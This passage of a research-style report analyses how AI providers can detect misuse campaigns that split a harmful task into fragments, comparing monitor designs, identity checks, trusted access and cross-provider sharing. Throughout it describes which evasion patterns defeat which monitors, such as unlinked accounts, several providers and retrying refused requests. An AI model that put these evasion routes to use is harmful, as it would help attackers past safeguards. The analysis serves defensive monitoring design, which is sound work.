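These results seem to conflict with the distributed-attack study, in which Brown and colleagues found that online clustering caught more campaigns at the same false positive rate. The studies differ mostly in their harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues used ordinary traffic that wasn't selected to ask for the same things as the attacker, so a monitor could gain a lot just by detecting that several accounts were working on parts of a hacking exercise.

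In the newer experiment too, five of the eight realistic monitors, including the version with online clustering, ranked requests for attack-related functions above ordinary requests about 97–99% of the time. They failed because refusing those functions also meant refusing the matched requests. If the test had contained only ordinary harmless traffic, several of these monitors would have looked useful.

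The monitor in the clustering study also had more to read than the monitors in the newer experiment, which received only the requests. It read the agents' working context, and in one example several sub-agents examined the same recording of network traffic. Shared material like this can link accounts even when the agents' instructions look unrelated. In the newer experiment, the researchers also designed the test so that wording couldn't identify the attacker.

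Both results can therefore be true of the same provider. Clustering should help most when a campaign's requests are unusual in the provider's traffic, and least when many harmless professionals make the same requests.

### How far the assumptions hold

The researchers made the matched requests indistinguishable from the attacker's by rotating which request belonged to the attacker for each function, while keeping everything a monitor could observe the same. This is a fair test of the theory, but it guarantees that no monitor can find the attacker by style. Real attackers may leave traces in their wording or timing, and public data don't show how often they do.

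The number of harmless users who want the same fragment also matters. When there were as many matched harmless requests as attacker requests, the judge with a running summary cut the attacker's first-attempt success to 40% on a second set of tasks. When there were about 11.6 times as many, the judge kept success to about the same level but wrongly refused 16% of the harmless requests, and no policy within the limits got success below 99%.

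The number of wrongful refusals depends largely on how often harmless users request the rarest fragment that each harmful goal requires. Suppose campaigns at the reference provider pursue 100 different goals, and each goal requires a fragment that only 50 harmless users request per day. An ideal defender could stop all the campaigns with 5,000 wrongful refusals a day. If 5,000 harmless users requested each of those fragments, it would take 500,000. Wrongful refusals also fall when several harmful goals require the same fragment, because refusing it blocks all of them. When 80% of the functions in the dataset were shared between tasks, the rate of wrongful refusals needed to stop everything fell from 17.5% to 13.4%.

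The judges were weak. All four used a model with 2 billion parameters and read at most 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched requests in the main test began with a block of background text longer than that, so in those cases the judges never reached the actual instructions. TwinGate, which did well in its own tests, read less than 5% of a typical request. Repairing its input improved its recognition of attack-related functions, but it still had no useful threshold within the limits.

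The low scores of these monitors are therefore poor evidence about a strong judge that reads everything. In a separate test, a larger model with 35 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.758 when asked whether a small set of requests completed a harmful task. To catch every set that did, it had to wrongly flag 48% of the others. Better models would probably improve on that, but the two-worlds argument also applies to them whenever the records are identical.

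The retry result depends partly on how a provider counts harm to ordinary users. The result assumes that every wrongful refusal counts, including repeated refusals of one person. If the provider counts only harmless tasks that never get an answer, retries don't worsen the ideal trade-off. But the provider would then have to refuse the same harmless users every time they tried again, and those users would be unlikely to consider that less harmful.

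The tasks were also synthetic and came from one field, and each needed only two to six functions. Every function was necessary, so a single refusal stopped the attack. A refusal does less to hinder an attacker who can get the missing piece from a textbook or another model.

Real providers have less information than the ideal defender because they don't always keep the history. OpenAI's zero data retention option keeps customers' content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. By contrast, Anthropic announced that business customers would have to accept 30 days of retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular but considered it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Anthropic has since softened the rule for eligible business customers.

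OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a compromise called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected violation. The announcement mentions people who coordinate across accounts, but doesn't explain whether the system can compare content from different customers. Either approach brings a provider closer to the ideal defender's complete history, but even that history doesn't show who combines the answers.

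### Identity checks and the cost of a new account

A provider can solve the two-worlds problem only by getting more evidence about who receives the answers, or by restricting what people can do with them. Verified identity is the most direct evidence. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check for certain uses, in which people show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.

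If a provider required identity documents from every user and compared them across accounts, it could link all of one person's accounts. A campaign spread over twenty accounts would then need twenty people's documents. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who users are, and doesn't mention comparing accounts.

Identity checks considerably reduce users' privacy. A verification company, Persona, holds the ID images and selfies, and Anthropic can consult the records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. People who want to ask anonymously about an illness or a repressive government may stay away. The check also excludes anyone without a suitable document, and Anthropic doesn't accept digital or temporary paper IDs.

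A privacy-preserving credential could reduce the exposure. A trusted issuer would check a person's ID once, and the person could then prove to the provider, without revealing their name, that they hold only one credential. The provider could link the person's accounts without learning who they are. Somebody would still have to run the issuer, and people without ID would have the same difficulty as before.

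Even perfect identity checks only link accounts to people, and an access coalition may include several people. Five verified colleagues who each ask for one fragment and share the answers would still look like five unrelated users. Identity checks do force a campaign to find more willing people or steal more identities, which hinders a lone fraudster more than a state agency.

Charging for new accounts works in a similar way. If each account required a $10 payment, a campaign with twenty accounts would cost $200. That might deter a casual misuser, but it would hardly matter to an espionage group. Even a single $10 charge might be a burden for a student in a poor country.

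A provider could instead make new accounts wait before they can use sensitive capabilities. Suppose 2% of the reference provider's accounts are less than a week old and send 2% of the million matched requests a day. Refusing all matched requests from those accounts would block 20,000 harmless requests a day, twice what the 1% limit allows. Applying the wait only to the rarest fragment of each goal would block fewer. The wait does not protect against misuse from older accounts, including stolen ones.

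### Trusted access

In trusted-access programmes, verified professionals ask for sensitive help through recognisable, lasting accounts. This groups their harmless requests by account, which is the favourable case in the theory. The provider can then be stricter with everyone else.

In the dataset, stopping every task required refusing 17.5% of matched requests. If 95% of the harmless users of each function were verified and no attacker was, the ideal defender would have to refuse only the other 5% of harmless users. Refusals would then fall to 0.9% of matched requests, just inside the limit. If only half of the harmless users were verified, the figure would be 8.8%.

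OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work on some models, and Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development. Individual applicants go through a government ID check and other identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, and the key makes a stolen password much less useful.

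OpenAI forbids members to resell their access or pass on requests for outside customers. When enforced, this rule helps keep one account from serving many unknown people. Members may test only systems that they own or have permission to test. A verified member could still misuse the access, but OpenAI would know whose account it was.

The programme leaves out many legitimate researchers. Approval isn't automatic, and individuals can't apply for Red. Only Red reduces refusals on OpenAI's most capable general models, including Astra, so an independent researcher normally gets the standard safeguards on those models.

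Mistakes in verification also have serious consequences for the people affected. OpenAI reports that after correcting a technical error in its own process, it removed access from some individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Support staff can't override a failed verification, and the programme isn't available in every region. For the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber, organisations must also connect from approved network addresses and use Private Safety Processing if they have zero data retention.

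### Evidence from what agents do

When a model acts through tools, the provider may learn which systems it touches. Sun and colleagues treat trusted records of execution as new information because the records can't be derived from the text of the requests. If one account scans a company's private server and another tries login details on the same server an hour later, the shared target is evidence that both are part of the same effort. Two accounts visiting the same popular website is almost no evidence of this.

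Execution records have to be trustworthy. A provider that runs the tools on its own computers can log what happened, but a result sent back by the user's software may be false or incomplete. If a user copies an answer and runs it elsewhere, the provider gets no execution record. Logging commands, files and network addresses also exposes a customer's confidential work, often in more detail than the prompts do.

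Restricting an agent's tools can limit what a campaign does through the agent, even when the provider cannot tell which accounts are working together. A provider might let an agent scan only systems whose owner has confirmed permission, or run code only in a sandbox without internet access. But legitimate testers then have to arrange permission in a form the provider accepts, and some harmless work needs internet access.

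### Sharing between providers

If a campaign uses several companies' models, a company that links its own accounts perfectly will still find only part of the campaign. To find the rest, the companies would have to share information about accounts, payments or the requests themselves.

OpenAI has described more limited cooperation, in which it is working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. This could help companies agree on how serious a new attack method is, but a provider couldn't use a rating to learn that its user was collecting the missing fragments from another provider. Anthropic says it shares identity data only with its fraud-prevention partners unless a valid legal process requires disclosure, so companies generally can't use its verification records to link users across their services.

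Weak signals, such as a shared network address, would match by chance even more often across companies than within one, because two providers that each have 10 million accounts have 100 trillion possible pairs between them. Providers would need a more distinctive identifier, such as a payment card or a verified document. They could compare encrypted versions of it to avoid exchanging full customer lists.

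If AI companies shared their flags on suspicious users, mistakes would be more serious. A toxicologist wrongly flagged by one company could lose access to several services at once, without knowing which company had flagged them. Sharing only confirmed cases would reduce that risk, but the warnings would come too late to stop most of the requests in a fast campaign that splits a task into fragments. Sharing would also not cover an attacker's own copy of an open-weight model.

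## Which split-up patterns a fixed budget can catch

A provider that doesn't have enough compute to run every kind of monitor has to choose which requests to read together. The example below fixes monitoring at 5% of the reference provider's serving compute, about 10^21 operations a day, and compares three ways of using it. The figures for the designs and campaigns are illustrative and fit the earlier worked examples, but a real provider would have to measure its own.

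### Three ways to spend 5%

| Component (illustrative share of serving compute) | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen on every exchange | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Judge on single exchanges | 4.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Cumulative reading of conversations | – | 2% | – |
| Account memory, and a judge for its files | – | 1.8% | – |
| Embedding and clustering | – | – | 0.8% |
| Cross-account judge | – | – | 3% |
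| Total | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The judge would use 20% as much compute as serving if it read all traffic. Design A uses the judge only on single exchanges and has enough budget to send it 24.5% of them. Designs B and C run the cascade described earlier, which uses 1.2% of serving compute and escalates 5.5% of exchanges. This leaves them 3.8% of serving compute for other monitors.

In Design B, a 4-billion-parameter monitor reads half of all conversations cumulatively. It keeps a cache so that it processes each exchange only once. Reading every conversation this way would take 4%, so reading half takes 2%. (If cached tokens were billed at a tenth of the normal price, the same 2% would cover only about a third of conversations.) The monitor reads every conversation in which the screen has escalated at least one exchange. With ten exchanges per conversation and independent escalations, that is 43%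 of all conversations, and a random sample of the others supplies the remaining 7%.

Design B's account memory is a written summary. Updating every summary after each conversation would take 4.8% of serving compute with a 4-billion-parameter model, so Design B uses a 1.2-billion-parameter model, which takes 1.44%. The remaining 0.36% lets the judge read 180,000 files a day at 10,000 tokens each. About 50,000 of these are conversations that set off an alarm, and 130,000 are the account histories that look most suspicious.

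Design C computes an embedding of every exchange with an 800-million-parameter model and assigns it to a cluster of similar exchanges. Comparing each exchange with a million cluster centres adds about 0.001%. The 3% for the cross-account judge is enough for 750,000 reviews a day, each covering 20 exchanges from one cluster.

### The campaigns and the assumptions

Each of the five campaigns has 20 fragments:

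- **One conversation:** the fragments arrive two minutes apart.
- **One account:** the user sends one fragment a day in 20 separate sessions, among ordinary requests.
- **Twenty accounts with shared traces:** each account sends one fragment, ten minutes apart, and the requests all include parts of the same server log.
- **Twenty accounts without shared traces:** the pace is the same, but nothing in the provider's records connects the requests.
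- **Four providers:** each provider receives five fragments, all in one conversation.

The screen escalates 10% of fragments when it escalates 5.5% of all traffic, and 40% when it escalates 24.5%. A judge flags a single fragment 5% of the time, but recognises the campaign 85% of the time when it reads at least six fragments together. All these chances are independent, which favours the defender. A campaign counts as caught if the design is more likely than not to stop it before the last answer.

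The six-fragment requirement is a guess, and a stronger judge might need fewer. The 85% is probably optimistic. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 94% of decomposed conversations when it read them whole and 73% when it read only the latest message. But that was with false alarms allowed on 10% of harmless conversations, and Design B can send the judge only about 1% of the conversations it reads.

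### Patterns against designs

| Campaign (illustrative results) | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Missed (33%). Reads one fragment at a time. | **Caught (76%)** at about the 7th fragment. Reads the whole conversation. The judge decides after the conversation monitor's alarm. | Missed (10%). Reads one fragment at a time. |
| One account, 20 sessions | Missed (33%). Reads one fragment at a time. | **Caught (64%)** after about the 14th fragment. Reads the account summary and selected exchanges. The judge of account files decides. | Missed (10%). Reads one fragment at a time. |
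| 20 accounts, shared traces | Missed (33%). Reads one fragment at a time. | Missed (10%). Each account's memory holds one fragment. | **Caught (74%)** at about the 15th fragment. Reads six or more fragments from one cluster. The cross-account judge decides. |
| 20 accounts, no shared traces | Missed (33%). Reads one fragment at a time. | Missed (10%). Each account's memory holds one fragment. | Missed (10%). The fragments are in different clusters. |
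| Four providers | Missed (10%). Reads one fragment at a time. | Missed (2%). Reads five fragments together. | Missed (2%). Reads one fragment at a time. |

For campaigns that a design misses, the percentage is the chance that the single-exchange judge flags at least one fragment on its own appearance, at any point in the campaign. In Design A, each fragment has a 40% chance of reaching that judge and a 5% chance of being flagged there, which gives 2% per fragment and 33% over 20 fragments. For the 1.2% cascade in Designs B and C, the chance over 20 fragments is about 10%.

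Design A is equally likely to catch each of the first four campaigns because it doesn't use any of the features that distinguish them. It is three times as likely as the basic cascade to catch a campaign, but it judges over four times as many exchanges and still misses two campaigns in three.

Design B can catch the single conversation if the screen escalates any of its fragments, which happens 88% of the time. The random sample raises the chance of a cumulative reading to 89%, and the judge recognises 85% of the campaigns it reads this way. The screen has usually escalated a fragment by the seventh, and the monitor then reads the conversation from the start, including the earlier fragments.

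The campaign on one account takes longer to detect because the summary is incomplete. Suppose the small model records the important detail from 60% of fragments, and each recorded detail has a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite. The expected number of details in the summary after n sessions is:

details kept = 0.6 × (1 − 0.95^n) / 0.05

This first exceeds six at the 14th session. The 64% also assumes a 75% chance that the account is among the 130,000 histories the judge reads, and that 75% is the least certain figure in the table. Even when Design B succeeds, the user has 14 of the 20 answers.

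Design C misses the single conversation because it counts only one exchange per session towards a cluster, so that a long harmless conversation can't trigger a review by itself. It misses the campaign on one account because the user's fragments are about different things and fall into different clusters, and Design C doesn't use account numbers. A sensible provider would add them, since looking up an account takes almost no compute, but it would still have to pay for a judge to read the account's history.

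When the fragments share traces, the provider can use the server log to group them into one cluster. Only exchanges in the most suspicious 24.5% of traffic are kept in the cluster. These include 40% of fragments, so the sixth qualifying fragment arrives at about the 15th request. There is an 87% chance that at least six of the 20 fragments qualify. The judge can be called only once for every 33 qualifying exchanges across all traffic, so detection also depends on the provider ranking the cluster high enough to be judged.

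Brown and colleagues found similarly late detection in their study of distributed attacks. On average, their ordinary monitor caught single-context attacks while the attacker was still obtaining access, but a distributed attack could complete essentially the whole intrusion before being detected. Their cross-account monitor worked best when the fragments left repeated, related evidence, as the server log does here.

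The result for four providers depends on how the attacker divides the fragments. If one provider received ten in a single conversation, Design B would have about a 69% chance of reading that conversation cumulatively and a 59% chance of catching the campaign. A provider that received five can read all of them and still have too little evidence to catch it.

The designs also produce different numbers of false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of the files it read, Design B would add 1,800 false alarms a day and Design C 7,500. If each took fifteen minutes to check, Design B would need about 56 full-time reviewers and Design C about 234. If Design A wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the additional 19 million exchanges it judges, it would add 19,000 false alarms.

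### Changing one setting at a time

The next table changes one setting and leaves the others as they were.

| Change (illustrative) | Campaign that moves from caught to missed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Screen escalates 1% instead of 5.5% | One conversation, Design B | The chance of a cumulative reading falls from 89% to 38% |
| Monitor reads the last five exchanges instead of the whole conversation | One conversation, Design B | The window holds five fragments and the judge needs six |
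| Account memory lasts 7 days instead of 30 | One account, Design B | The summary holds about four details |
| Cluster memory lasts one hour instead of one day | Shared traces, Design C | Two or three qualifying fragments remain in the cluster |
| Review takes one hour instead of a few seconds | One conversation, Design B; shared traces, Design C | Both campaigns end before the verdict |

Raising the screen's threshold reduces the cascade's compute overhead from 1.2% to 0.3%, and fewer conversations qualify for cumulative reading. But the screen then passes only 2% of fragments, so two out of three such campaigns never trigger an escalation and are not selected for reading, even though the conversation contains enough evidence. If the provider used a larger random sample to keep reading half of all conversations, the chance of catching the campaign would return to about 54%.

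A five-exchange window would also cost more than a cached reading of the whole conversation. A ten-exchange window would still catch the campaign if half of the gaps between fragments each held one harmless request, because the window would contain six or seven fragments.

Keeping more text may bring diminishing returns. When testers attacked Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor, it flagged harmful requests more often as the earlier text in the same conversation grew, but the flagging rate stopped rising somewhere between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. At the reference provider, 8,000 tokens is eight exchanges. The rate kept rising with more related activity in other sessions.

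The account memory has to last about 14 days to catch the campaign that sends one fragment a day. If the user sent one every three days, even 30 days of memory would be too short, because it would hold ten fragments and the small model would have kept fewer than six of their important details. Lengthening the cluster memory is less clearly useful, because old harmless exchanges also accumulate and cause false alarms.

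The same campaigns rank differently by how much review delay they allow. The single conversation ends 26 minutes after the seventh fragment, so a verdict that takes longer comes too late. The campaign with shared traces allows 50 minutes, and the campaign on one account allows nearly a week. A provider with few reviewers could therefore have people review slow campaigns and use an automated judge for fast ones.

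### Where more compute helps

Another 2% of serving compute would let Design B read every conversation cumulatively. Its chance of catching the single conversation would rise from 76% to 85%, and the verdict would come at the sixth fragment.

For another 3.36% in overhead, the provider could write the account summaries with the 4-billion-parameter model. If that model recorded 90% of the important details instead of 60%, the judge would have six of them by the eighth session instead of the 14th. The total overhead would be a little over 10%, and the user on one account would get six fewer answers. In both cases, the provider already knew which requests belonged together but was reading them too rarely or recording them poorly.

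Doubling Design C's budget would not help it catch the 20 accounts without shared traces. The judge could then review 1.5 million clusters a day, but no cluster would contain more than one fragment of the campaign. In Sun and colleagues' terms, stored state can preserve a signal that links requests but can't create one.

Design A seems to be an exception. If its judge read every exchange, at an overhead of 20.1%, it would flag at least one fragment in 64% of campaigns, including those from unlinked accounts. But it would be just as likely to flag a harmless user who sent the same request, so with a million such requests a day, it would refuse 50,000. At its original 5% budget, Design A already refuses 20,000, or 2%, which is twice the limit that Sun and colleagues set in their experiment.

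A refusal is also weak protection if the attacker can try again. If each attempt were independent, one retry of every refused fragment would reduce Design A's 33% to under 1%. Sun and colleagues measured a similar drop in protection in a setting chosen to favour the defender. A word-pattern classifier limited attack success to about 9% on the first attempt, and matching requests to known fragments kept it at zero. After one retry, attacks succeeded about 99% of the time against both.

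For a campaign spread across four providers, a reliable report from another provider about one more fragment would help Design B more than any amount of its own compute. Pramod and colleagues point out that when a task is divided among several AI agents, a monitor can combine the agents' records only if the company running the monitor controls those agents. The best agent to monitor is the one that hands out the subtasks, because its record contains all of them. If that agent runs on the provider's own platform, its calls link the subtasks without any clustering. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the attackers' own software handed out the subtasks.

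The provider could also split the original 5% budget across more kinds of monitoring. Reading only conversations with at least two escalated exchanges would cover 10% of conversations and use 0.4%. The cascade would use another 1.2% and account summaries 1.44%. That would leave about 2%, enough to judge account and conversation files (0.26%), run a smaller embedding model (0.3%) and run a cross-account judge (1.4%).

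This mixed design could catch all three campaigns that Designs B and C catch between them, but with less margin. The chance of catching the single conversation would fall to 52%, and the second escalation would typically come at about the 17th fragment instead of the first at the 7th. The cross-account judge would make 350,000 reviews a day instead of 750,000, so the cluster with the server log would have to rank higher to be reviewed. A provider that knows which pattern causes the most harm would do better to concentrate its spending on that pattern.

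### Published budget analyses

Several studies work out how to divide a limited budget between monitors, though mostly for tasks other than decomposed misuse. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, divide it between an activation probe and a larger model, which they call the expert. Cascades often escalate the inputs about which the probe is least certain. Pona and colleagues instead train a second probe to predict how much the expert would improve the score:

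value of a call = expert's probability for the correct label − probe's probability for the correct label

The provider uses held-out examples to set a threshold on the predicted value so that the escalation rate stays within budget with a chosen confidence (90% in the tests). When the expert was much better than the probe and the budget allowed escalating 35% of inputs, this method's AUC was 0.04 higher than that of escalating by uncertainty.

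The two rules differ most when the probe is confidently wrong. In one example, the probe gave a very low score to a conversation about damaging someone's car. The new rule still escalated it to the expert, which an uncertainty rule would not have done.

More expert calls stopped helping past a certain point, and the new method then left part of its budget unspent. Methods that had to use their full quota could get worse if the expert's score replaced the probe's, because the expert was sometimes wrong where the probe had been right. When the expert was a weak model, few calls were worth making.

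These tests covered high-stakes conversations, such as medical ones, rather than misuse campaigns, but the definition also explains Design A's poor return. If the screen and the judge would both classify a lone fragment as harmless, sending it to the judge has almost no value. The call becomes valuable once the provider can send five related fragments along with it.

*Send a SCOUT First* (2026) allocates detectors for prompt injection and also controls spending with one threshold. An operator with a latency limit picks the safest threshold that meets it, and an operator with a safety target picks the cheapest threshold that meets that target. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) chooses among more classifiers. It uses dynamic programming, which solves a problem in smaller stages, to decide which classifier to query next and when another query isn't worth the cost.

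A cheaper judge can score higher than a more expensive one. *ScopeJudge* (2026) compared eight models as judges of 4,897 tool calls by security-testing agents. Experts had labelled each call as inside or outside the permitted scope. The models were scored on F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 0.66 at $0.006 per call, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.60 at 2.9 times the cost. *ScopeJudge* still recommends Opus to teams that can't tolerate a miss and can handle the extra escalations. Violations made up 7.7% of the test calls, and the ranking could change at a more realistic rate.

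The studies support reserving expensive calls for cases where they are likely to change the result. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites similar evidence from Greenblatt and colleagues, who got much better results by combining a trusted weak model, an untrusted strong one and human reviewers than by using any one of them alone. But Pona and colleagues, *Send a SCOUT First* and *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* all focus on choosing who should judge a fixed input. In the worked example, changing the input itself brings larger gains.

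A provider comparing designs therefore needs to know more than how much compute each one uses and its recall. Sun and colleagues recommend that tests of stateful monitors also report the unit over which evidence accumulates, such as a conversation, account or cluster, and the reason to think that one party receives all the answers within that unit. They also recommend that the tests include harmless users who ask for the same things and measure what happens after a block.
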